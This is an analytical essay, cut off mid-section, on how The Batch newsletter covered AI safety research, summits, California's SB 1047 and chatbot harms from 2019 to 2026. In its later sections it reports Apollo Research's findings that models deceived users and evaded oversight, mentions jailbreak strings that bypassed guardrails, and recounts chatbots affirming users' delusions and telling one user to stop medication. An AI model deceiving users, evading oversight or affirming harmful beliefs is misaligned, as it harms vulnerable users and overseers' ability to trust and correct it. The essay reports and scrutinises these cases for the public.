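# How The Batch's news pages cover AI safety research, laboratories and incidents

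## The news pages and their first stories on AI fears, 2019 to 2022

DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, publishes *The Batch*, a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI). The company's founder, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, has also worked at Stanford University, Google Brain and the Chinese search company Baidu. The oldest issue in the newsletter's online archive is dated 17 April 2019. In it, the publisher promised readers regular updates on AI, "with an emphasis on helping you build a career or business in it". Numbered issues followed, probably from August of that year, and in 2026 the archive list, *The Batch Newsletter*, contained 361 posts.

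An issue opens with a letter to "Dear friends", which Ng usually signs. The news pages follow, with a handful of unsigned stories whose writers call themselves "we". The stories of April 2019 carry the byline "Analytics DeepLearning.AI", and the Halloween issues of 2019 to 2022 name no editor or reporter. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "we" includes Ng, which matters to anyone asking whether the news and the letters differ.

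DeepLearning.AI also sends out Data Points, a digest of much shorter items. *Sign up for Data Points* describes it as six stories twice a week, without advertisements, which its editors choose and summarise with a note on why each one matters. The company promises the perspective readers know from DeepLearning.AI and Ng, and every edition quotes his latest letter. At least in the digest, the publisher openly links its news selection to its founder's outlook.

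The publisher has money at stake in how people feel about AI. It sells courses on the subject, and the advertisements in the Halloween issues of 2019 to 2022 are all for its own courses and events. Ng also has other companies. In the first numbered issue of The Batch, he announced that DeepLearning.AI, Landing AI and AI Fund, three businesses "in our AI ecosystem", would share an office in Colombia. AI Fund builds and finances start-ups, and in June 2025 Ng described it on The Batch's front page, *What Matters in AI Right Now*, as a venture studio that he leads. All three businesses gain when more people build things with AI. This gives the publisher a reason to like stories in which a danger turns out to be an engineering problem, though it doesn't make the coverage wrong.

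### How an ordinary story works

A story opens with a headline and a sentence or two of summary, followed by labelled parts. "What's new" describes the event, "How it works" explains the method or product, mostly in bullet points, and "Behind the news" gives the history. "Why it matters" covers the consequences, and "We're thinking" ends the story with a short paragraph of opinion. The writers add other parts as needed, such as "Key insight" for a research paper or "Yes, but" for an objection. The story on the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, an issue of November 2026, includes a "Yes, but". The writers give their own judgments in "Why it matters" and "We're thinking".

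A borderline story from June 2026 closes The Batch's issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. It covers a study by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues at five American universities, who asked whether state media affect the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from vast amounts of web text, so if a government controls most of what people publish in a language, a model that learns from that text might pick up the government's view of itself.

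The researchers first examined training material. In a large public collection of Chinese web text, they found more than 40 times as many documents from state media as from Chinese Wikipedia. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet the first half of each of the 1,000 most repeated 20-word strings in the state-media documents. The models reproduced the second half almost exactly about 3 to 5 percent of the time. A model that had not learned the strings in training would almost never do so.

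For the main test, the researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a given leader is good, and filled them in to make 828 prompts in Chinese and in English. Bilingual judges read both answers to each question and picked the one more favorable to the country. They picked the Chinese answer 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to half, for questions about other countries. If the Chinese answers were simply warmer in tone about everything, the second figure would have been high as well.

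Two further tests gave similar results. On 822 political questions that Chinese-speaking users had actually asked ChatGPT, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's government than the English one nearly 75 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68 percent for GPT-4o. This evidence is weaker because language models, rather than bilingual readers, judged the answers. Claude 3 Opus judged Claude 3 Sonnet's, and GPT-4o judged its own. The researchers also compared 37 countries. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers in the languages of countries with the strictest media control were more favourable than the English versions 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent where control was light.

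All of this is reporting, and it is dense for a newsletter. The writers begin to give their own view in "Why it matters", where they warn that models may promote agendas at odds with their users' values. That goes a step beyond the results, since the study measured the slant of answers and not their effect on anyone. In "We're thinking" they go further and point out that governments now have an obvious incentive to plant material in training data. The inference is sensible, but none of the experiments in the story tests it.

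A reader who skips only the last two paragraphs still absorbs a little of the writers' framing. In the summary at the top, the writers refer to "popular" language models, but the two they name were about two years old, and the same issue leads with much newer ones.

### Halloween 2019

Once a year, in its Halloween issue at the end of October, The Batch drops its usual format and devotes each story to one fear about AI. The 2019 issue, *Daemon Spawn, AGI Takeover, Deepfake Deluge, Bias Crisis*, covers six. Five are about harm that AI could do: a machine intelligence turns on humanity, deepfakes (realistic fakes that AI generates) wreck public trust, surveillance ends privacy, biased data makes institutions unjust, and machines take everyone's job. The sixth is a fear for the field itself, that disappointed investors will bring on an "AI winter" in which research money dries up.

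The parts have new names. "The fear" states the worry in its most lurid form, and "What could go wrong" and "Behind the worries" give reasons for it. The verdict comes under "How scared should you be", followed by advice under "What to do".

"AI Goes Rogue" is the story about losing control of AI. The fear is that a computer becomes sentient, thinks better than people do, perhaps improves its own software and hardware, sees no reason to obey inferior minds, and enslaves or exterminates them. The story notes that AI already runs important systems in finance, security and communications. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, could use access to such systems to crash markets, launch missiles or fake messages.

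The writers offer thin grounds for the fear. They argue that humans dominate other species by being smarter, so a smarter computer could dominate humans, and that computers are faster than brains and can store more. They put brain signals at about 60 miles per hour and computers at the speed of light, "roughly 1.5 million times faster", but those figures give a ratio of about 11 million. More importantly, the story omits the main worry of researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. These researchers worry about a capable system that pursues a badly specified aim very well, which doesn't require the machine to be sentient or resentful. The writers make the danger depend entirely on the machine awakening, which is an easier fear to dismiss.

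The writers firmly dismiss the fear, calling it "pure speculation" that general intelligence will emerge from machines that learn to play games, watch security cameras or solve language puzzles. For a timetable they cite Martin Ford, an author who asked prominent AI researchers when AGI would arrive and got guesses from 10 to nearly 200 years. They misidentify his 2018 book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*, as *The Truth About AI*, a phrase from its subtitle, and date it to 2016. That error matters less than what they conclude from the guesses, which is that readers who worry about a takeover have plenty of time to work on safeguards. The conclusion follows from the longest guess but not from the shortest, which put AGI around 2029.

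The advice is to worry about people first, because the danger for now is "rogue humans" who turn existing AI to harmful ends. A code of ethics that a computer could read "would be nice", but international agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would probably do more good. A reader could accept this argument about priorities without accepting the timetable.

Three of the other five verdicts are worrying. The writers call it a good bet that companies' systems unfairly favour some people until an outside audit shows otherwise. They expect an arms race over deepfakes in which the fakers have the advantage, and they tell readers that someone is probably watching them already. They see little reason to worry about jobs in the short term, citing a McKinsey estimate that automation would replace fewer than 5 percent of the world's workers by 2030, and they see little sign of an AI winter.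 The writers thus take present harms seriously but dismiss the distant one, along with job losses and an AI winter, the two fears that would have been bad for enrolment.

In his letter in that issue, Ng jokes that when an AI project fails, it is probably not because the neural network became sentient, refused to classify cat pictures and set out to enslave humanity. His view is close to that of the news story, as far as a joke can be compared with an article.

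### Other monsters, 2020 to 2022

The Batch's 2020 Halloween issue, *Halloween Special! Skeletons in the AI Closet*, mentions AGI only once, in the introduction, as one of the previous year's fears. The five new fears are disinformation, national rivalries that split the research community, the cost of giant models, unfair outcomes, and "black boxes" (systems whose decisions nobody can explain).

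The black-box story comes closest to safety research, since explaining what happens inside a network is one way to check on it, though the harms it describes are already happening. State governments in Arkansas and Idaho used models that cut healthcare benefits for thousands of people, who typically could not find out why. But the writers mostly discuss how scared to be in terms of adoption, citing a survey of technology workers in British finance in which 89 percent named lack of transparency as the main obstacle to using AI. The bias story similarly leads with the fear that unfair outcomes will destroy trust in the technology, although the writers also say that more biased systems are bound to come to light. Two of the five stories, one on rivalries and one on costs, are about the field's own troubles.

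The Batch changed its format again in 2021 with *Halloween Special! Monsters of AI*, which puts its evidence under "Horror stories" and its verdict under "Facing the fear". The story closest to a loss of control is about explosive drones. Libya's government had reportedly sent autonomous quadcopters after retreating insurgents. The drones identified targets by face and object recognition, then dived and exploded. People lose control in the sense that a machine chooses whom to attack and no human answers for its mistakes, but the story doesn't suggest that the machine has aims of its own. The Batch reported that 30 countries backed a ban and that China, Russia and the United States had blocked it. It did not quite call for a ban itself, but said that an effective one needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and that machine learning engineers should help to draw it.

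The same issue discusses foundation models, large general models that developers train once on web data and others adapt to their own uses. More than 100 Stanford researchers had described how flaws in such a model could affect the systems built on it. They warned that adapting the model could amplify its biases, and that it could leak private details or be used to generate fake news. The Batch's writers thought it impractical for every user to audit such a model and wanted public and private research centres to do it. They were harsher on the big technology companies. After Facebook's leaked documents, Google's break with its ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and a federal investigation of Tesla over 11 crashes, they concluded that the companies' lack of restraint had strengthened the case for regulation.

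By October 2022 the titles had become more frightening than the stories. The Batch sent out one issue with the subject line *Happy Halloween! Neural Nets Awaken, Foundation Models Go Rogue*. Its story "The Black Box Awakens" covers claims of sentience, including a tweet by OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever that large networks might be "slightly conscious" and the belief of a Google engineer, whom the company later fired, that its LaMDA chatbots were sentient. The writers found no evidence that models have understanding or consciousness. But they add that science has no falsifiable test for self-awareness in a computer, and that until it does they will take such claims with "a shaker full of salt".

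"Foundations of Evil" is a story about chemists, not about a model going rogue. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a drug-discovery model that ranked molecules by predicted toxicity, fine-tuned it on toxic compounds and reversed the ranking so that the deadliest came first. In six hours it designed 40,000 toxins, including known chemical weapons that were not in its training data. The work was a demonstration and hurt nobody, but the researchers thought others could easily repeat it with open-source tools.

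The writers' verdict on this is the most cautious in the four issues. They wrote that it was hard to avoid the conclusion that the safest course is to evaluate every new model for potential harm and restrict the dangerous ones. They then softened that conclusion. Scientists and businesses would resist, they wrote, the tests would miss threats nobody had yet imagined, and without international agreement other countries could ignore the rules. Perhaps the best anyone could do was to keep looking for misuses and ways to block them. Still, the writers had raised the option of restricting models, and had done so in response to a danger that came from people, which was broadly in line with the 2019 advice.

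Of the 21 stories about fears in the four issues, only "AI Goes Rogue" deals directly with an AI system escaping human control. None is about alignment research.

Ng's letters for those Halloweens are humorous and no guide to his opinions on any of this. The 2020 letter has a mock glossary, the 2021 letter has puns and a panda costume, and the 2022 letter has a complaint that researchers are smuggling multi-headed beasts into computers, a play on multi-headed attention, a component of language models. The website of The Batch files all four under "Just For Fun". His serious views appear in other weeks or later years. Ng wrote in a September 2026 letter, in The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026), that he had often called fears of AI overhyped. The next month he opened The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) with a sober remark about fear-mongering as a way to win publicity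 and sway investors.

A comparison of the news with the editorials therefore needs to separate what the body of a story reports, what its verdict lines add, and what Ng argues in the same issue's letter, or in a letter from the same period if that one is about something else. The body can be alarming while the verdict is reassuring, as in "AI Goes Rogue", and treating them as one would hide the difference. Disagreement between verdict lines and letters is more informative than agreement, because the same person may have worked on both.

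## Extinction warnings, safety institutes and new laws, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the fear that The Batch's writers had once called pure speculation became ordinary news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Bengio had also signed the pause letter.

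Ng answered the pause letter on 12 April, at the top of The Batch's issue *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*. He called its premises "sensationalistic and unrealistic". He argued that a pause was unworkable unless governments stepped in, that government intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation, and that six months would make little difference on a "decades-long journey toward AGI". Somebody who expected AGI within five years would have less reason to accept that last argument. The issue's four news stories cover a shortage of computing power, Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, Stanford's AI Index and ways to detect machine-written text, but none reports on the proposal.

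Hinton's fears had made the headline of an earlier issue that year, The Batch's *AI Scares Deep Learning Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Radio Tests AI DJs*, whose letter announced a course made with OpenAI. In June, the week after the extinction statement, The Batch's *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI; LAION Tests Copyright Law* carried a letter and a news story on the same subject. Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He cited four sceptics, including the linguist Emily Bender, who regards talk of doom as a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. But he also wrote that he respected some of the signatories and felt obliged to keep an open mind, and he promised to speak to people who believed in the risk and report back.

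The news writers reported Bengio's fears without disputing them. Bengio had told the BBC that he felt "lost" and questioned the value of his life's work. He feared that militaries, terrorists or people with a grudge would use AI to do harm, such as by developing chemical weapons, and he wanted governments to regulate AI developers much as they regulate drug companies and aircraft makers. The writers also mentioned a blog post in which he described how someone might build "rogue AIs" that pursue their own goals, and how these might cause a catastrophe. They left out the steps in that argument, which a puzzled reader most needed. They noted that LeCun had downplayed some of Bengio's concerns.

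The writers' comments are mild. Under "Why it matters", they say there is little doubt that AI poses hazards and that debate is heated about which are most pressing. Under "We're thinking", they accept an ethical duty to minimise harm and wish Bengio "great fulfillment in the next phase of his stellar career". Neither section repeats Ng's scepticism, although his letter opened the same issue.

By the end of the year, the news pages had moved much closer to his position. *High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of 2023 in The Batch, recorded nearly 34,000 signatures on the pause letter. It then urged readers to weigh the harm that regulators might do against "highly unlikely catastrophic scenarios", and gave no source or estimate for "highly unlikely". The story has no "We're thinking" section at the end, so this opinion appears under the label "Striking a balance", in what looks like the body of the report.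 A summary on The Batch's *Responsible AI* page shows the same attitude when it describes talks between the United States and China as an attempt to avert "hypothetical AI catastrophes".

### The summits and the European law

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Batch's *AI Safety Summit Mulls Risks* opens by saying that political leaders and executives "agreed to regulate AI", but the details it reports don't support that claim. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration agreeing to jointly study dangers such as disinformation, cyberattacks and biological hazards. They promised to address risks at home but announced no specific programmes. Ten countries were to nominate experts to a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

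The Batch gives one bullet point to the founding of the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had agreed to let governments test products before release, and the institutes would run the tests. The writers don't explain what the institutes would look for or what would happen if a model did badly. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* is a little more specific about the companies' promise, saying that eight leading laboratories agreed to give several governments early access to their models.

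The "Yes, but" part cites unnamed critics on both sides. Some researchers wanted concrete limits on AI, while others accused the speakers of promoting fear, especially Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who had compared the risks to a pandemic or nuclear war. The writers lean towards the second group in "We're thinking". They applaud the meeting but worry that exaggerated fear will lead to rules that stifle innovation and limit open source development. They also "heartily agree" with Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden, who set a very high bar for any restriction on open source.

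A follow-up summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. According to The Batch's *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, 27 countries and the European Union, this time without China, agreed to develop risk thresholds for AI models. A threshold might concern a model's ability to evade human oversight or to help somebody make weapons of mass destruction. Sixteen companies promised to keep evaluating their advanced models and to stop developing any model that crossed a threshold if they could not reduce the risk. Ten of the countries and the EU also wanted safety institutes beyond those in the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore.

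Under "We're thinking", the writers report that Ng spoke at a forum held alongside the summit and talked with many government leaders. They found it encouraging that most leaders "seemed to give little credence to science-fiction risks, such as AI takeover". But the governments had just named a model's evasion of human oversight as a possible threshold, and such evasion is a large part of what people mean by AI takeover. Officials sometimes sign things they privately doubt, but the agreement is still better evidence of what governments took seriously than their conversations with one guest, the newsletter's founder.

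The Batch covered the EU's AI Act in much more detail. *Europe Clamps Down* goes provision by provision through the draft that negotiators agreed at the end of 2023. The draft bans some uses under particular circumstances, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. In "high-risk" areas such as education, employment and border control, developers must assess their systems and supply detailed proof of safety. Makers of general-purpose models must report their training data and procedures, unless the models are free and open source. If a model poses "systemic risks", its maker must also report on security tests and incidents, even if the model is open source. The article rightly points out that nobody had made clear what counts as a systemic risk.

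The Batch's writers conclude that it is best to regulate applications instead of underlying technology such as foundation models. A rule about applications might govern the use of a model to screen job candidates, while a rule about technology applies to the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The writers favor the first kind because one model can serve many harmless purposes, and its developer can't foresee them all. They do not address here the argument that some dangers, such as skill at designing weapons, are present in a model whatever its intended use, and that nobody can recall its weights once the developer has released them. Governments gave that argument as their reason for testing models.

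### How much method the writers explain

The news pages did cover safety research in these years. The *Responsible AI* page lists a story on OpenAI's framework for evaluating the risks of its models and deciding whether to limit their use. Another story reports that Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed that GPT-4 could deceive users without being explicitly prompted to.

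A story in the issue of 12 April 2023 covers three methods from university researchers for detecting machine-written text, a defence against misuse rather than a way to align a model. It goes into detail about the method from John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who changed how a language model picks its next word. A program converts the previous word into a number and uses it to start a random number generator, which puts 20 percent of the vocabulary on a blacklist. The model then becomes less likely to choose those words. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector can rebuild the lists and count the blacklisted words. A much lower count than in ordinary text indicates a watermark. The researchers detected 99.6 percent of watermarked passages, with little effect on how predictable the text was.

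A programmer could build a rough version from The Batch's description. The article also mentions that attackers might defeat the watermark by paraphrasing, but it omits how often the method flags human writing by mistake. The 99.6 percent figure is hard to judge without that rate.

The writers are just as concrete about DetectGPT, from Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford. The method rewords a passage 100 times by masking 15 percent of the words and having a second model fill the gaps. If the suspected model assigns the original a much higher probability than the rewordings, that model probably wrote it. The method needs the model's output probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide. In "We're thinking," the writers note that detectors can lead to false accusations of cheating, and they predict that competition will discourage companies from adding watermarks. These judgments are sober,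 and the writers explain the evidence for them better than they ever explained the evidence for Bengio's.

### Halloween 2023

Ng reported back on the risk that AI could cause human extinction in the letter that opens The Batch's *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*, the Halloween issue of 25 October 2023. The people he had sought out worried that a bad actor would use AI to create a bioweapon, or that an AI system would wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

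Ng reasonably asks people who predict a catastrophe how it would happen. But he names none of the people he consulted and describes each scenario in only part of a sentence, so readers can't tell whether those people were vague or his summary was. His comparison with aliens doesn't settle much either. Nobody can prove that AI or aliens won't wipe out humanity, but one may be far more likely to do so than the other, and a regulator needs to know how likely.

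Most of the letter is about the harm that such fears do. Ng reports that high school students taking courses from Kira Learning, which he discloses is in AI Fund's portfolio, said they were apprehensive about AI because it might lead to extinction. He doesn't say how many students said this. He also says that some individuals profit from fear by collecting speaking fees, non-profits by raising money and legislators by attracting campaign contributions. He adds that lobbyists for some large companies wanted governments to require licences for large models, which would hold back open source competitors.

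The news pages begin with an unsigned introduction about monsters as the nights grow longer, which ends, "We propose a six-month pause in Earth's orbit around the sun." The joke mocks the pause letter. The next five stories cover dangerous chatbot advice, crime, lost training data, jobs and an investment bubble. None examines extinction, though the letter is almost entirely about it.

"AI Turns Deadly" has the most alarming title but offers the least evidence of harm. AI-generated guides to edible plants sold on Amazon encouraged readers to gather poisonous mushrooms. When a user listed water, ammonia and bleach as ingredients, a New Zealand supermarket chain's recipe bot produced a recipe for lethal chloramine gas. The National Eating Disorder Association withdrew its chatbot after it told a user with anorexia to keep losing weight. The article suggests that language models "may already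 have claimed their first victims", but it reports no death or injury in the three cases.

They reassure readers that models are becoming safer as researchers learn to align them with human preferences. They credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. They also credit Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides the training, and mention that the constitution for the company's Claude models stresses human rights and harm reduction. The story names these methods without explaining them. The methods also don't address every case in the story, since a safer chatbot doesn't stop someone from selling a careless mushroom guide.

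The next story, on crime, is less reassuring. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had found strings of text that made language models ignore their guardrails and give harmful information, and the same strings worked on quite different models. The Batch calls AI security "a real problem". The story on jobs is more reassuring. The writers note that of 11 American occupations thought to be at risk of automation, nine grew between 2008 and 2018, but that was before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. They conclude that workers who know how to use AI are likely to replace those who don't, a belief that benefits The Batch's publisher, which sells AI courses.

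### Halloween 2024 and SB 1047

A year later, in his letter of 30 October, Ng tried to explain why some people who know AI well take what he considers extreme positions. He wrote in The Batch (2024) that companies that train large models gain if governments burden their competitors, and that entrepreneurs can impress investors by suggesting that their technology could destroy the world. Others, he wrote, get attention, or a market for services that help companies comply with new rules. He also offered a psychological explanation, in which someone who is praised for a mild warning makes a stronger one and then feels bound to stay consistent with it.

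That may well describe some people, but it could equally describe a sceptic with an admiring audience, and it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Ng partly concedes this, writing that motives are hard to guess and that substantive arguments matter most. He encourages people to be open about their own motives and says he strongly favours open source, but he doesn't mention his business interests there.

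The introduction to the news pages includes a joke about a whisper that might come from a rogue superintelligence, but again none of the five stories is about one. Four cover energy use, programmers' jobs, leaked benchmark answers and models that deteriorate when they learn from other models' output. The fifth, "Innovation Dies", presents regulation as the danger. Its main example is California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that the state legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

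Ng had campaigned against the bill. In The Batch's *Blenders Versus Bombs* he objected that it could make developers liable for what others did with their models. After the veto he opened his letter of 2 October with "We won!", and the contents page of that issue, in The Batch (2024), lists no news story on the subject. "Innovation Dies" takes the same side. It calls the veto "a narrow escape" and favors rules that restrict applications, "not the underlying technology that enables them". It also dates the veto to October, but the veto came on 29 September, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024). Ng's letter had correctly placed it on the previous weekend.

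The Batch's description of the bill is more contentious. It says the bill would have held developers liable for unintended harms, such as a model helping someone commit theft or a cyberattack or design weapons of mass destruction. It adds that the bill required a "kill switch", a problem for open-weights models because anyone can download, modify and run them. The bill's supporters described it differently. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #42* (2024), developers would have had to test frontier models for hazardous capabilities and take steps to reduce catastrophic risks. The centre was not neutral, since its Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the bill's main duty was for a company that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing.

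A month before the Halloween issue, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) had already argued that opponents misrepresented the scope of the kill switch and which developers the bill covered. In the bill's final text, the shutdown duty applied to models and copies that the developer still controlled, which removes most of the difficulty The Batch saw for downloaded weights. The complaint about liability is stronger, because a developer could have been sued over a disaster that somebody else caused with its model. But the bill concerned disasters, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so the word "thefts" is misleading about the scale.

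The writers also simplify Newsom's reasons for the veto. They report his view that the bill missed real risks and could have unintended consequences, but omit his statement in the veto message, quoted by thezvi, that "Safety protocols must be adopted." Newsom then convened a working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed. When they covered SB 53, The Batch's writers summarized SB 1047 as a bill that would have required companies to undergo outside audits and held them legally responsible for what people did with their models.

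## Experiments on model behaviour and harm from chatbots, January 2025 to January 2026

On 8 January 2025, The Batch (2025) ran the story *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* under the headline "When Good Models Do Bad Things". It covers experiments by Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, who found that several leading models sometimes deceived people or evaded oversight when their instructions conflicted with other information they received. The researchers call this scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers or users do not share.

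The writers describe the behaviour as a flaw left over from training. They say models pick up good and bad human habits from web text, and training on human preferences doesn't remove all the bad ones. They call deception rare, and unsurprising in systems that can get facts wrong more than 10 percent of the time. That comparison is loose because a made-up fact is a mistake, whereas the behaviour in these tests changed with the incentives in the prompt. Making models more accurate might therefore not fix it.

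Under "We're thinking", the writers warn against reading "intent" into a model's deception. They call such issues "engineering problems to be solved, self-aware forces of evil to be vanquished", evidently omitting a "not" before "self-aware". The intended sentence, like the 2019 story "AI Goes Rogue", offers a choice between a machine that becomes self-aware and no great danger. A system could evade oversight without being aware of anything. Many alignment researchers would also call this an engineering problem, but doubt that anyone will solve it in time.

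In February, Ng opened his letter in issue 288 of The Batch by quoting US Vice President J.D. Vance, who had said at the AI Action Summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The summit followed the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. The picture with the letter shows "Responsible AI" written on a wall, with "Safety" crossed out in blue paint. The issue's headlines cover OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and web agents, but not the summit.

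"Responsible AI" emphasizes what people do with a model. The phrase suits fraud or disinformation, but it fits the January story less well, where the problem was the models' own behaviour. Governments were dropping the word "safety" too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

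### Halloween 2025 and a missing story

The Halloween issue of 29 October 2025 seems to be missing a story about scheming. The web address of the email edition (The Batch, 2025) contains the words "scheming models". One question in the introduction is whether people are building "Digital tricksters that pursue their own aims at our expense", which is close to a definition of scheming. But the issue's four stories are about delusions, an investment bubble, shrinking supplies of web data, and autonomous weapons.

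The website edition, The Batch's *Monsters of AI*, has the same four stories, but its introduction replaces the mention of tricksters with a question about autonomous weapons that "hunt in packs like wolves". The editors most likely planned a story on scheming and dropped it after somebody had written the introduction for the email. Neither edition gives a reason, which could have been as ordinary as a missed deadline. The Batch returned to scheming in January 2026, in a story about training models to confess.

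Ng's letter advertises DeepLearning.AI Pro, a new paid membership, and doesn't discuss any of the fears. In the first news story, "Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes", the writers say that language models are agreeable, persuasive and tireless, so they can affirm a user's mistaken beliefs and draw the user further into them. Some people call the result "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis.

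The story gives five cases:

- A 26-year-old software developer in Toronto spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after ChatGPT persuaded him that he was living in a simulation.
- A 42-year-old accountant in New York came to believe the same thing. ChatGPT assured him that he could jump off a building without falling if he truly believed he could fly. The delusion lifted after he asked it more questions.
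- A woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. The agency had received seven complaints of this kind.
- A 16-year-old boy killed himself after using ChatGPT for several hours a day. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed safeguards against such conversations, and the company later said it had added protections for users in distress.
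- A 14-year-old boy killed himself in 2024, moments after a chatbot from Character.AI had professed its love for him. His mother sued the company, which argues that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's comments as speech.

The writers also cite Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who said that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people who already have mental-health problems, but that there is evidence of them in people without such problems. He said the users typically spend many hours with a chatbot, often instead of seeing people, sleeping or even eating. The writers also report that OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April because it made ChatGPT agree with users excessively.

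The writers conclude that "AI psychosis has affected very few people as far as anyone knows". They add that millions of conversations with chatbots are helpful, and recommend regular contact with friends, family and strangers. The first three cases they describe involve delusions, but the last two are suicides, and they don't say that either boy was delusional. Even if AI psychosis is rare, their conclusion doesn't show how often chatbots harm people in distress.

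### How few is "very few"?

OpenAI published its own estimate of distress among its users in the same week as the Halloween issue. The Batch's *Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots, Better Images Through Reasoning* reported it in November. By that estimate, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of suicidal intent or excessive emotional attachment to the chatbot, or roughly 1.2 million of the 800 million people who used it each week.

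That is a tiny share of users but a very large number of people. The estimate does not refute "very few", because it counts people who show signs of distress, many of whom may have been unwell before they used ChatGPT. It also leaves out psychosis and mania, the conditions closest to the Halloween story. OpenAI estimated separately that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of those conditions. Nobody knows how many of them a chatbot made worse. The evidence showed at most that few cases had come to light, and "as far as anyone knows" is a weak qualification for such a reassuring sentence.

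The November story mostly covers changes the companies made. Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, falling to zero by 25 November, and planned stricter age checks. OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to people with severe mental illness, suicidal thoughts or strong attachments to AI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this progress would let the company offer erotica to verified adults from December.

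The writers quote OpenAI's test results without examining them. In 1,000 conversations related to mental health, the share of desired responses in crises rose from 27 to 92 percent, while undesired responses reportedly fell by 65 percent. If every response was either desired or undesired, the undesired share would have fallen from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent. The two results therefore probably come from different measurements, which the writers do not distinguish.

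In "Why it matters", the writers say that a depressed, underage user and a permissive chatbot make "a worrisome combination". They are more reassuring in "We're thinking", where they cite a study in which 5.3 percent of Americans had thought about suicide during 2024, and call that "far higher" than the 0.15 percent among people who use ChatGPT. But the first figure covers Americans who had such thoughts at any time in a year, and the second covers users worldwide whose conversations showed signs of distress in a week. Plenty of people who think about suicide also never mention it to a chatbot. The comparison makes ChatGPT's users look unusually healthy, but the story gives no evidence that they are.

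The writers were calmer about regulation here than they had been about SB 1047. They reported without objection that California had passed a law that bars exposing minors to sexual content from chatbots and requires support for users at risk of suicide. The law regulates a use of AI, as they had said they preferred. They also reported that 44 state attorneys general had warned xAI, Meta and OpenAI to restrict sexually explicit material. xAI had introduced sexually explicit chatbots in July, and its chatbot Grok was the subject of another story, "Governments vs. Grok", in January 2026.

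Ng's letter in the November issue also begins with a troubled teenager, an 18-year-old who had written to him, afraid that AI would leave him no meaningful work by the time he graduated. Ng reassured him that AI that can do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer", and blamed hype for the fear. While Ng was worried about what young people believe about AI, the first news story below his letter is about teenagers who may have been harmed by what chatbots said to them.

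### Training a model to confess

The Batch covered model misbehaviour again in January 2026, in the issue *LLMs Go To Confession, Automated Scientific Research, What Copilot Users Want*. The lead story, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, describes work by Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit when it had broken its instructions.

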